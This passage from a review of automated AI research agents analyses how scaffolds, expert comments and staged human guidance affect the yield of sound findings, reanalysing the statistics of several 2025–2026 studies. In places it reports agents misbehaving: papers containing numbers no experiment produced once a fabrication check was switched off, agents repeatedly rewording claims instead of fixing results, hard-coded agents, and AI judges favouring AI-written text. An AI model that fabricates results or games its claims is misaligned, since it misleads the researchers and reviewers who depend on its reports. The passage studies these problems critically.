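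Fei and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", in which a researcher checks a result, acts on what the check reveals and questions the overall approach. They think the gap lies in the models, because the same patterns occurred in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But no model ran in more than one scaffold, so the study cannot establish whether the models or the scaffolds are responsible. Six of the eight models ran only in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a different scaffold. The shared weakness could come from something that all three scaffolds lack, such as a rule that blocks a paper until the agent has dealt with a known flaw. Fei and colleagues did not test whether a better scaffold would help. They are also less confident in their labels for failures of judgment than in those for mismatches between paper and code.

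### Can a better scaffold make agents change course?

In *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on the scaffold. They say an agent may record the right lesson in a file that the component planning the next experiment never reads. Their system sends each lesson to the part that needs it, such as the planner or the writer. An audit of its records found eight clear cases in which a result changed a later decision, usually in the next round. They did not compare the system with others, so the audit shows only that such changes can happen and that people can trace them.

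SAGE is a more direct test. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, argue that agents usually write a single explanation of a failed experiment and act on it, which favors whatever is easiest to change. SAGE separates the diagnosis from the decision:

1. It summarizes how the results changed over successive attempts.
2. A model proposes three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run.
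3. A separate, skeptical critic rates how serious each problem is.
4. A fixed rule selects the response, from a small repair to a redesigned experiment or a new hypothesis.

One of the numbers in the first step measures whether progress has stalled:

decay = 1 − (last gain ÷ first gain)

If successive attempts improve a score by 10, 4 and 1 points, the decay is 0.9, which suggests that more tuning will achieve little. SAGE can abandon a hypothesis at most twice, and another check stops it from abandoning one merely because a valid experiment found a weak effect.

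Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a version of the same system that lacked the structured diagnosis, using the same model and budget on 12 topics. SAGE obtained relevant measurements on 11 topics and the simpler version on five. Two of the simpler version's failures had technical causes unrelated to the method. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the simpler version on five. The simpler version tried only small refinements, while SAGE moved on to deeper changes in seven of its 11 successes. In a forecasting project, for example, SAGE first repaired a program that ran no experiment, then traced implausible error scores to a mistake in how the program calculated them.

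Three machine-learning specialists, who did not know which system wrote which paper, rated SAGE's work on six topics 5.67 out of 10. They gave The AI Scientist-v2 4.72 and the simpler version 3.00. All three systems used the same model, so the scaffold made a difference here. But an AI reviewer using a strict conference standard gave every paper it scored from SAGE and the simpler version only 2 or 3 out of 10.

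Many of SAGE's rescues involved programs that did not run or measured nothing, problems that the agents in the shadow evaluations could already fix. SAGE did less to correct a poor choice of experiment. On a biology topic, it redesigned the experiment three times without fixing the underlying defect. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, SAGE could end without writing a paper. It did so on a statistics topic after running out of attempts, while the simpler version produced a paper with unsupported claims.

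The scaffold therefore seems to matter most when an agent has already recorded the problem. Fei and colleagues suggest that a system could reject a paper until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This rule has a weakness, because agents could keep changing the claim, as they did in the shadow evaluations. A stricter rule could require a new experiment, but the agent would still have to think of a good one. No scaffold can check a paper against an alternative the agent never considered.

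An agent's ability to revise its hypotheses depends on the model. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes agents record each hypothesis, attach evidence to it and reach a verdict. On one task, with three runs per model, less capable models proposed fewer hypotheses and could not refine or combine them. In one run, the agent proposed three hypotheses, carried out calculations, and abandoned all three without connecting any results to them.

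## How do expert comments on ideas change the yield of sound and novel findings?

An expert who reads an idea before the agent writes any code can point out a useless metric in a few sentences. A scaffold can make the agent respond to a bad result, but only after the agent has spent time on the experiment. CodeScientist offers the most direct evidence on whether expert comments help, because Jansen and colleagues ran the same 50 ideas with and without them. Six ideas led to findings that passed every check when the agent had the comments, and four of those six findings reappeared without them.

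The yield was 50% higher with expert comments. The comments show how they could have raised it, but the comparison is too small and too one-sided to establish that they did.

### From 2,000 ideas to six findings

The ideas concerned AI agents in virtual environments, mostly text games. A late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated them from 57 recent papers and ten tested pieces of code. The expert looked through a sample and kept the first 50 that seemed feasible, distinct and free of obvious flaws in their methods. These were not the best 50 of the 2,000, and nobody knows how many findings the rest would have produced.

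| Stage | What remained | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | About 2,000 ideas | The model |
| Selection | 50 ideas, with five attempts each | One expert |
| Flagging | 19 findings | The model, from its own summaries of the runs |
| Outside review | 13 findings | Three researchers who read the papers |
| Code review and replication | 6 findings | One of the developers, who read the code and logs and reran the experiments with more samples |

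The yield was therefore 6 out of 50, or 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 24 percent.

The standards for soundness and novelty were both modest. The outside reviewers graded soundness on a four-step scale, and the top three steps counted as "minimally sound". The lowest passing grade allowed flaws that might shift the measurements slightly but would not change the overall conclusion. A finding failed on novelty only if exactly the same work already existed. Applying an existing model to a new task with minor adjustments counted as "incrementally novel". A finding passed if at least two of the three reviewers gave it passing grades.

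All 19 findings passed the novelty test, and the six that failed outside review failed on soundness. Gupta and Pruthi found that reviewers can easily miss an earlier source, so the novelty of the six accepted findings is less certain than their soundness. Jansen and colleagues also checked these six against the literature and describe them all as incremental. One, for example, combined earlier results showing that language models judge their own confidence poorly and that they struggle to predict how a game will change.

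Reading the code and repeating the experiments made a much larger difference. The internal reviewer rejected seven of the 13 findings that the outsiders had passed. Three disappeared with larger samples. The other four had a random baseline, a partly hard-coded agent, a program that never used the graph it built, or a test too easy to show a difference.

Four of the eight findings that all three outside reviewers passed on both scales still failed the internal check. The internal reviewer also objected to all six findings that the outside reviewers rejected, so the same six successes would probably have remained without any outside review.

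This is the firmest result in the study because it is based on specific errors and failed replications. It depends on one reviewer, who helped develop the system, but that reviewer could only veto findings, which limits how much a stake in the system could inflate the count. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that other errors may have been missed, so they call the six "candidate discoveries".

### What the expert wrote

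CodeScientist gives the expert's comment to its planner along with the idea and the code library. A comment usually runs to a few sentences and can change the metric, the test or the information that a model receives. The published list covers the 19 flagged findings, of which 17 had a comment. These are the six successes:

| Finding | Main advice in the comment |
|---|---|
| A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has predicted the next state of a game correctly | Have a second model score how much of each prediction is right, and include the last two or three turns in the prompt |
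| Models predict simple properties, such as yes-or-no values, better than text | No comment |
| Models write more faithful text games in several stages than all at once | Clarify where the starting templates come from, and consider an AI judge if text matching fails |
| Models are poor at combining standard resistors to reach a target value | Count answers within 1, 5 or 10 percent of the target |
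| Models are barely better than chance at predicting whether an action will succeed | Define success by the game's response, and include some past turns |
| An agent with a graph-based memory does better in a difficult discovery game than one without | Measure progress on the task, not the game's knowledge score |

The comment on confidence shows how a small change can decide whether an experiment produces any result. The idea was to calculate the correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

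r = covariance of confidence and accuracy ÷ (SD of confidence × SD of accuracy)

Here SD is the standard deviation. The idea included no method for scoring predictions written in ordinary language. An exact-match check might have marked nearly every prediction wrong, because a model rarely reproduces a game's description word for word. If accuracy were always zero, its standard deviation would also be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

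The expert suggested giving partial credit, with a second model comparing each prediction with what happened. The planner adopted this and also added the two previous observations to the prompt. In the published run, the system collected 642 predictions from 50 games. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.16, so the original hypothesis that confidence would track accuracy was wrong.

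Partial credit from an AI judge has its own drawback, because inconsistent scoring pulls the measured correlation toward zero. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.16, it would have to account for about 90 percent of the variation in the judge's scores.

The advice about resistors solved a similar problem. Suppose a model must reach 500 ohms by adding two resistors from a common series of standard values, which includes 27, 33, 180, 330 and 470. No pair adds up to exactly 500, so an exact-match rule would mark even the best possible answer wrong. If the experiment allows a tolerance, 470 + 33 = 503 counts as correct at 1 percent, while 330 + 180 = 510 counts at 5 percent but not at 1 percent, so the experiment can distinguish a good answer from a fair one.

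### Why partial scores helped less than expected

The most frequent advice was to measure an agent's partial progress instead of whether it finished a game. The expert's reason was that most agents never complete these tasks, but many get part of the way and earn a score between 0 and 1. A formula like the one used earlier for win rates shows how much this matters:

n ≈ 7.84 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₂)²

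Here μ is each agent's average score, σ is its standard deviation, and *n* is the number of games each agent needs. If a new agent finishes 4 percent of games and the old one finishes 2 percent, detecting the difference would take about 1,140 games per agent. If the new agent also raises the average partial score from 0.3 to 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 63 games per agent are enough to detect that increase. CodeScientist's instructions suggested 25 to 50 games for a pilot experiment, so a real improvement in completion would usually have gone undetected.

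But the reviewers rejected all seven flagged findings whose published comments recommended partial scores over completion. (One of the seven comments duplicates another and may be a copying error.) Three failed to replicate, two relied on a random baseline, and two involved hard-coded agents or environments. The only similar case that succeeded was the graph-memory agent, whose comment recommended a progress score for a different game.

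A more sensitive metric also picks up differences that are due to chance. If only finishing a game counts and neither agent ever does, both score zero and the system has no difference to report. Partial scores nearly always differ a little, and small samples and repeated attempts make it more likely that a chance difference will look like an improvement. The advice was still right, but it should have come with a recommendation to use a larger sample, which was missing from all three comments on the findings that failed to replicate.

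The comments also did little to fix weak baselines, which were the problem in four of the 13 rejected findings. For the goal-tracking agent, the expert noticed that the idea named no established agent to build on, but did not specify a baseline. For another idea, the expert expected the agent to beat a random agent and did not object to that comparison. No expert asked, in any of the four comments, for a comparison with the same agent without its new feature.

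CodeScientist also failed to follow some good advice. For an idea about managing social relationships, the expert warned that the test needed to be reasonably complex and have a clear measure of performance. The internal reviewer later rejected the finding because the test was too simple and nobody had validated the measure. Even the successful experiment on predicting actions left out the past turns that the expert had recommended including. CodeScientist's debugging loop compares the code with the plan, not with the expert's comment, so it cannot detect advice that is missing from the plan.

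### The same 50 ideas without comments

To see what the comments contributed, Jansen and colleagues ran the 50 ideas again without them. The rerun kept the expert's selection of ideas, the chosen papers and the tested code, so it was not fully automated. It produced four of the original six findings. The researchers call this a nominal reduction of about a third and warn that they cannot tell whether the missing comments or the system's natural variation caused it.

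Variation alone could easily have done so. The comparison starts with six findings chosen because they had succeeded the first time, and some of that success was luck. A rerun with the same comments would probably have lost some of them too. If each finding has the same independent chance of returning, the expected losses are as follows:

| Chance that each finding returns | Expected number returning, of six | Chance of losing at least two |
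|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 89% |
| 70% | 4.2 | 58% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 34% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 11% |

If each finding had a 70 percent chance of recurring, about four of the six would recur even if comments had no effect. That rate is plausible for this system. An idea with five attempts has a 70 percent chance of producing its finding at least once if each attempt has a 21 percent chance, and only 41 percent of all attempts ran to completion. The internal replication tested whether an effect held up with more samples, so it does not show how often the system would build a working experiment from scratch. A second run of the 50 ideas with the comments would have measured the rate of recurrence directly, but Jansen and colleagues do not report one.

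They also do not report whether the rerun led to any sound and novel findings that the original run had missed. Such findings would also count toward the yield. If two new ideas had succeeded without comments, the yield would have been 12 percent in both runs.

Even if there were no new findings, the result would be weak evidence. The standard test for paired results of this kind ignores the ideas with the same outcome in both runs and looks only at those that changed. If comments make no difference, an idea that succeeds in only one of the runs is equally likely to succeed in either. With two losses and no gains, the exact two-sided p-value is:

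p = 2 × (½)² = 0.5

A split this uneven would therefore occur half the time by chance. Even five losses and no gains would give p = 0.06, so the comparison could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold only if all six findings had been lost and no new ones had appeared. It had almost no chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

One of the six findings, about simple properties and text, had no comment, so removing the comments could not have changed that experiment's instructions. At most five findings could therefore have depended on the comments. The paper does not identify the two findings that disappeared, but if the uncommented one was among them, its loss was due to chance.

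Comments could still be useful. A true increase from 8 to 12 percent would be valuable, since a comment takes only minutes to write, but detecting it with separate groups would take about 880 ideas per group. The experiments would cost roughly $37,000 at CodeScientist's average. If the system flagged findings at the same rate as before, people would also have to review about 670 of them, and reading that much code would probably be the greater obstacle. Running every idea both with and without comments would reduce these numbers somewhat.

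### One hundred ideas with no human input

The other comparison comes from an early pilot in which CodeScientist generated and ran 100 ideas without human input. Two of them led to findings that passed an internal review, a yield of 2 percent. The difference between this and 12 percent is harder to attribute to chance:

| Comparison | What differed | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 50 against 4 of 50 | Comments | 0.5 |
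| 4 of 50 against 2 of 100 | Selection of ideas, version of the system | 0.10 |
| 6 of 50 against 2 of 100 | Selection, comments, version of the system | 0.02 |

The figure of 4 of 50 is based on the assumption that the rerun without comments had no new findings. The top row uses the paired test described above, and the other two rows use Fisher's exact test, which compares the success rates of separate groups.

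The difference between the pilot and the main experiment is probably not due to luck alone, but the comparison cannot show what caused it. According to Jansen and colleagues, the pilot often repeated ideas, and its experiments failed more often during debugging. Many ideas also used the wrong metric or were very hard to implement. Having an expert select ideas would remove some of these problems, and improving the system would remove others. The pilot's lighter review is unlikely to explain the difference, because it gave findings fewer checks to pass.

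If we nevertheless take all three yields at face value, the sixfold difference splits into two parts:

12% ÷ 2% = (8% ÷ 2%) × (12% ÷ 8%) = 4 × 1.5

Selection and the newer version together account for a factor of 4 in the sixfold difference, and comments account for the remaining factor of 1.5. Neither estimate is reliable, but they show that comments should not be credited with all of the difference.

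A fourfold gain from selection would not require unusual foresight. Selection changes the yield as follows:

new yield = old yield × (share of good ideas kept ÷ share of all ideas kept)

An expert who keeps half of the good ideas but only one in eight of all ideas quadruples the yield per idea run. Much of this gain can come from discarding ideas the system has no realistic chance of building. Half of the potential findings are lost, but generating another idea takes far fewer resources than running it.

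### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

Experts do much worse when all the ideas are feasible. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether specialists in natural language processing could tell which of two methods from published papers had scored better. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with access to a paper search, was right on 64.4 percent of the same pairs. That is a difference of only seven pairs, but the model was also right on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585 pairs from several fields. Models without this training did no better than chance.

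These results are compatible with the case for selection in CodeScientist. CodeScientist's expert was screening out duplicates and unworkable plans, while both methods in each pair here had already worked well enough for someone to publish a comparison. Recognizing an experiment that will fail is easier than predicting which of two good methods will perform better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas to train small models to make such predictions.

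Software can also learn to do some of the easier screening. *HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes an idea generator that takes into account what CodeScientist can do. Twelve experts rated its proposals 0.78 points more feasible, on a 10-point scale, than those from Si and colleagues' earlier system. When CodeScientist tried 40 proposals from each system, 20 of HARPA's and 11 of the earlier system's succeeded.

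Vasu and colleagues then had CodeScientist run 1,222 HARPA proposals, of which 29 percent succeeded, and trained a small model on the outcomes. Given one proposal that had succeeded and one that had failed, the trained model picked the successful one 81 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the same model without training. The trained model was much less reliable at judging which proposal was more interesting, agreeing with a larger reference model only 55 percent of the time.

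An experiment counted as a success here if an AI-written summary classified it as faithful to the proposal, which is a weaker standard than the original study used. Nobody checked whether the results were sound and novel. An automatic summary had also flagged the experiment with the unused graph as interesting. HARPA therefore supports selecting ideas that the system can test, but it cannot show that this increases the yield of real findings. It did not test expert comments either.

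### Has anyone repeated the test?

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison, or to have counted how many sound and novel findings result when experts comment briefly on a larger set of ideas. The closest studies address different questions.

*DeepInstructor* (2026) tested detailed comments on research ideas over three rounds of revision. The comments improved the ideas more than the instruction "Please improve your idea" did. The stronger of two models benefited more, which supports the view that a model must be capable enough to act on specific criticism. But an AI wrote the comments, not a human expert, and the test measured the ideas rather than the findings they led to.

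Other work varies human involvement more broadly. *AutoResearchClaw* compares seven levels of it, and *PaperClaw* (2026) reports equal scores for one autonomous paper and one human-guided paper on a different topic. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a short comment on an idea. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports about one success for every ten ideas, which looks similar to CodeScientist's yield. But success there meant improving on a published baseline, and people had filtered out some of the ideas, so the similarity is not evidence about the effect of comments.

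Researchers have also begun to automate CodeScientist's other human inputs. *CodeDistiller* (Jansen, Hassan and Narasimha, 2026) built CodeScientist's library of tested code automatically from public materials science software. On 50 tasks, a specialist judged the resulting experiments more scientifically sound than those from a general library in 58 percent of cases and less sound in 22 percent. A better library helps with the coding, but it doesn't help the system recognize that its baseline is too weak.

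The need for comments may also change as models improve, as Jansen and colleagues predicted in 2025. Scoring partial progress is already standard in text games, so a current model may do it without being told. Advice that depends on a particular experiment, such as which rival explanation to rule out, may be harder to replace. The original comparison used a 2024 model, so it doesn't measure how much either kind of advice would add now.

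## At which stage does human input help most, and how detailed must it be?

Jansen and colleagues tested expert comments only between the idea and the plan. Later studies tested advice at other stages and at different levels of detail. Their results generally favor specific advice at a few decisions, some before the experiment and some after it, over a one-line instruction at the start or an approval at every step. But the tests were small, and AI judges did nearly all the scoring.

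Four studies from 2026 compare kinds of human input directly. *AutoResearchClaw* varies the stages at which advice arrives. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues) varies how detailed the advice is. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) compares papers that its system, PaperClaw, wrote with and without human guidance. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues) narrows an agent's starting topic step by step.

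| Study | Task | Size | Input compared | Who scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoResearchClaw* | Write a paper on a small machine-learning question | 10 topics | Scripted input at 0 to 23 stages | AI judge | Quality of 4.0 with no input, 7.3 with input at six decisions, 5.2 with input at every stage |
| Li and colleagues | Build a benchmark for research agents | 3 benchmarks | None, one sentence, a detailed brief, advice during the run | AI solvers and AI judges | Detailed briefs led to harder benchmarks |
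| Ye and colleagues | Write a paper | 2 finished papers, 1 stalled draft | Continuous guidance or none | One AI judge | 7.0 with guidance, 6.5 without, 3.0 for the stalled draft |
| Si, Chu and colleagues | Arrive at the idea of a published paper | 152 papers | Four levels of detail in the starting topic | AI judge with a human-edited checklist | A closer match at each level |

### Advice at six decisions or at all 23 stages

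AutoResearchClaw divides a project into 23 stages. In the test, it worked on ten questions under seven regimes. One question was how best to handle rare classes in a data set. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Regime | Where input arrived | Valid papers (of 10) | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted (of 10 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
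| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | All six Pre- and Post-Experiment decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The published acceptance rates, such as 87.5 percent for CoPilot, leave out topics without a valid paper. The last column includes those topics, which narrows CoPilot's lead but doesn't remove it.

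Step-by-Step covered the same six decisions as CoPilot and 17 more, yet its papers scored about two points lower on matched topics. *AutoResearchClaw* attributes the gap to Step-by-Step's input being mostly bare approvals. Approving a list of search terms gives the system nothing to act on. This explains why the extra input didn't help, but not why it would make papers worse, especially since the paper states that each regime received the same advice at the stages it covered. Chance may account for part of the gap. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.65 for seven acceptances against five. The result is fair evidence that routine approvals add little, but weak evidence that they do harm.

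Early and late advice corrected different faults. On one topic, early advice made an experiment feasible by cutting it from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, and specified which statistical tests to use. A feasible experiment can still lead to a paper that overclaims, and late advice addressed this by keeping conclusions in line with the measurements. It could not help runs that had produced no measurements. Of the 13 runs without a valid paper, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper if it has no usable results. Some of these runs lacked a software package or a data set, and others had plans too large for the time allowed.

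A simple model shows why the two kinds of advice might be worth more together than apart. Suppose a paper is acceptable only if its experiment is informative and its claims match the results:

P(acceptable) = P(informative experiment) × P(claims match results)

If each probability is 0.45 without advice and 0.85 with it, the chance of an acceptable paper is 20 percent with no advice, 38 percent with either kind alone and 72 percent with both. These probabilities are illustrative, but the actual counts of two, three, three and seven acceptable papers out of ten follow the same pattern. The Gate-Only result is also consistent with this pattern. Gate-Only had three interventions, as many as Pre-Experiment or Post-Experiment, but spread them over both halves of the project, and five of its papers were acceptable.

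One topic, a comparison of eight cross-validation methods for small data sets, shows what useful advice looked like. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods had exactly zero bias and zero variance. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued and the system wrote a paper that could not determine which method was best. In CoPilot mode, the system was advised to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one fitted the time limit, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The new experiment found differences between the methods, and the paper scored 8 instead of 4, although both scores came from the system's own quality check.

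### How much of the gain came from the advice?

The runs varied a good deal by chance. Post-Experiment received no advice until the result analysis, so until then it was the same system as Full-Auto. Yet it produced valid papers on six topics, while Full-Auto did so on eight. Since nearly all the failures came from missing results, most of that difference must be luck, and a two-topic difference between other regimes could be luck too.

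Repeated attempts also helped. In a separate test on the same ten topics, the fully automatic system made three attempts at each, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring paper. The mean quality was 5.62, above every regime in the table except CoPilot, though only three papers reached the acceptance score. Picking the best of three scores inflates the average, so the comparison with the other regimes isn't fair. But a run costs only $3 to $15, so the benefit of two more runs is a reasonable baseline for judging the value of an expert's time.

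On a larger set of 25 topics, human advice made much less difference. Two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis of the results, and checked the claims against the recorded output. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, and Full-Auto scored 0.596. About four-fifths of the difference came from better analysis, while the execution score barely changed, from 0.562 to 0.578. The advice seems to have helped the system interpret its experiments more than it helped the system run them.

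*AutoResearchClaw* does not report fabrication for each regime, but its separate test in fully automatic mode suggests that a software check matters a great deal. The system keeps a list of every value its experiments produced and rejects a paper whose main sections contain any other number. A manual audit found no fabricated results in the selected papers when this check was on. When it was off, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, and three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

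The comparison also used scripts instead of live experts to insert prepared advice at fixed stages, a limitation that *Agon* (2026), a paper on a rival system, also points out. The test may overstate the value of human input because a script always delivers its advice on time and doesn't get fatigued by repeated approvals. It may also understate that value because a script cannot respond to anything unexpected.

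### One sentence or a detailed brief

Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked an agent to build a benchmark of ten tasks for testing other research agents. The agent ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and had ten rounds to improve its work. In each round, AI models attempted the tasks. The goal was to make the benchmark harder, as measured by lower scores, but five AI judges also had to find it valid, correct, feasible, useful and sound overall.

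People gave the agent one of four kinds of direction. The examples paraphrase two of the benchmarks:

| Feedback | What the person supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | General rules only | The agent chose its own subject |
| Coarse | One sentence on the aim | Test whether an AI can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism |
| Fine-grained | A detailed specification and selected sources | The same aim, with labeled review data and real correspondence from journals and a conference |
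| Fine-grained, also during the run | Further instructions after seeing the results | Replace excerpts of code with complete files |

The first example became Rebuttal Bench. A second benchmark, Graveyard Bench, asks whether AI assistants avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed. Two of the models that attempted the finished benchmarks had played no part in guiding their design, so their scores are the better test:

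| Benchmark | Feedback on the proposal | Nemotron's score (of 100) | Claude Opus 5's score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Coarse | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Fine-grained | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | Coarse | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Fine-grained | 52 | 84.4 |

For Nemotron, the one-sentence instruction made almost no difference on Rebuttal Bench, and the detailed brief halved the score. Li and colleagues conclude that direction must be concrete to help much. The results for Claude Opus 5, the stronger of the two models, don't fit this conclusion as well. Its Rebuttal Bench score fell by 15 points with the one-sentence instruction and by another 17 with the detailed brief. On Graveyard Bench, the two drops were 7 and 6 points. On both benchmarks, the one-sentence instruction produced about half of the total improvement.

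Each setting was a single run, and the run without feedback chose a different subject, so its scores are not a clean baseline. The detailed briefs also came with selected sources, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated from that of the material. The material may matter a lot. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for economics in which software first lists the variables in a data set and checks for gaps. Two researchers judged 69 of 79 questions feasible when the idea generator was given this summary, compared with 34 of 82 when it was given only the name of the data set and a broad field. Some of the detail that helps an agent is therefore information about what is available, which does not have to come from an expert.

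### Does a narrower topic lead to better ideas?

Si, Chu and colleagues studied the value of detail at the very start. They took 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks in 2026, gave an agent each paper's references and a general direction, and compared its ideas with the published one. A checklist asked whether an idea contained each element of the original, with 1 point for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. The overall score was a weighted average:

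score = 0.20 × problem + 0.25 × gap + 0.25 × motivation + 0.30 × method

The agent's closest idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average when the direction was as broad as "Agent Safety". It fully matched 42 percent of the items on the general problem but only 12 percent of the items on method. The researchers then tried four levels of direction, from a broad field to a precise research scope, without revealing the problem or the method. The match improved with each more precise level.

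This measures similarity, not quality, and a narrower topic raises similarity almost by definition. If a field contains 50 problems worth a paper and a narrow scope contains five, an agent that picks at random will choose the published problem 2 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second, with no better judgment. The agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that Si, Chu and colleagues chose because its training ended before the papers appeared.

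When the study's agent received the complete human idea, including the method, and had to plan the experiments, its plans still scored only 0.36. It tended to choose common models and standard metrics instead of ones suited to the question. A different plan may be just as good, but the low score shows that even a detailed idea leaves many decisions open. A full specification is not enough either, since every agent in *Into the Unknown* fell short of requirements scientists had set in advance.

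Agents' ideas were closest to the human ones for empirical studies, at 0.49, and furthest for new benchmarks, at 0.18. That may be one reason direction made such a large difference in Li and colleagues' benchmark-design task. Results from benchmark design may not carry over to research where agents need less help choosing what to do.

### Advice for a run that has stalled

People can also wait until an agent gets stuck. Li and colleagues tested this with a third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, which asks models to repair code that runs without errors but trains a worse network. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run in two. One copy continued alone, and the other received three instructions:

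- Give the solver a job that takes several hours.
- Build each task from complete source files, not excerpts.
- Grade a repair by how the program behaves compared with the original faulty version.

Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the best benchmark from the unaided copy and 64.2 on the best from the guided one. Nemotron scored 83.8 and 48.8. The two copies had the same history, subject and sources, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between briefs, although it is still only one split. The instructions told the agent how to carry out an aim it already had, and none of them changed what the benchmark measured.

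Two project diaries describe turning points at which a person redirected the agent. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a person noticed that progress had leveled off and told the agent to try new structures instead of tuning settings. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), the agent had avoided installing any extra software in its first round. A person then told it to look for a more significant question and allowed it to install the software it needed to read real climate observations. Neither project included an unguided run for comparison.

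PaperClaw offers limited evidence for its conclusion that guidance mainly improves the weakest runs. It bases this on a guided paper and a completed autonomous paper both scoring 7.0, while an autonomous draft without any results scored 3.0, but its own table gives the completed autonomous paper 6.5. The two finished papers scored the same for soundness and experimental rigor, and the guided paper's advantage was mainly clarity. They were also on different topics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of guidance. The stalled draft shows that an autonomous run can fail badly, but PaperClaw does not report a result for that same run with human help. The conclusion is plausible, and the split run on SilentTrain Bench supports it better than PaperClaw's own data do.

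### Where researchers choose to step in

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) offered an early version of this choice. A person supplies the research idea in both modes, and in autonomous mode the agents then work alone. In co-pilot mode, a person reviews the result of each subtask and either lets the agents continue or has them repeat it with notes, for example to add a missing paper or technique. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a follow-up, states that co-pilot mode can improve the research. This need not conflict with the poor results of Step-by-Step in AutoResearchClaw, because a reviewer in Agent Laboratory can send work back with a reason instead of only approving it.

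Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required an AI as the first author of every paper and asked the human co-authors how much of the work the AI had done at each of four stages: hypothesis, experiment, analysis and writing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage in 23.3 percent of the 253 complete submissions, but in only 14.9 percent of accepted papers. By those figures, about 12 percent of the almost fully automated papers were accepted, compared with 21 percent of the others. A gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

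Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage made up 56.7 percent of submissions and 55.3 percent of accepted papers, which makes the pattern look even weaker. If human involvement helped, a modest amount seems to have been enough. The figures are also self-reported, and the people who were more involved may have been more experienced or started with better questions.

People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design than to analysis and writing, which shows where they preferred to help but not where their help had the most effect. One of the three top papers, about AI agents in a job market, began with a general prompt. According to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025), an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork described the kinds of problems the company deals with and asked ChatGPT for ideas. Another team needed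 help much later. Its AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in San Francisco's towing fees, and an economist found the mistake by checking the original source.

### Why the studies disagree about early input

In AutoResearchClaw, early advice alone raised a paper's quality score by only a quarter of a point. In Li and colleagues' study, a detailed brief at the start made the benchmark much harder, as shown by a sharp drop in solvers' scores. The difference in tasks may explain much of this contrast. A benchmark's difficulty depends heavily on the choice of task and source material, which the brief settled. A research paper also needs a working experiment, a sensible reading of the results and accurate claims, and each of these can go wrong after a good start. The two scores also measure different things, since a benchmark can be hard without being a sound and novel finding.

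It is difficult to conclude more than this because the judges were AI. Muse Spark built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmarks' quality. The judges caught some faults, such as tasks that gave away their own answers, but a published sample suggests that they missed others. Li and colleagues write that Graveyard Bench never shows the solver the failed idea. In the sample task, however, the solver is told the idea, lockable boxes for pesticides, given the trial that found no benefit, and asked whether the evidence refutes it. This tests whether the solver can read a paper rather than whether it can avoid a dead end.

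AI judges of finished papers have their own biases. *Agon* cites a study in which three AI reviewers gave papers by a system called NORA an average score of 7.73, while six human experts gave them 6.01. The gap was largest for scientific rigor and writing. The AI judges' bonus probably depends on how a paper reads, which would make comparisons between regimes unfair in a way that a uniform bonus would not. When Li and colleagues asked two leading models to choose between sections of published papers and AI-written replacements, the models chose the AI version in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons.

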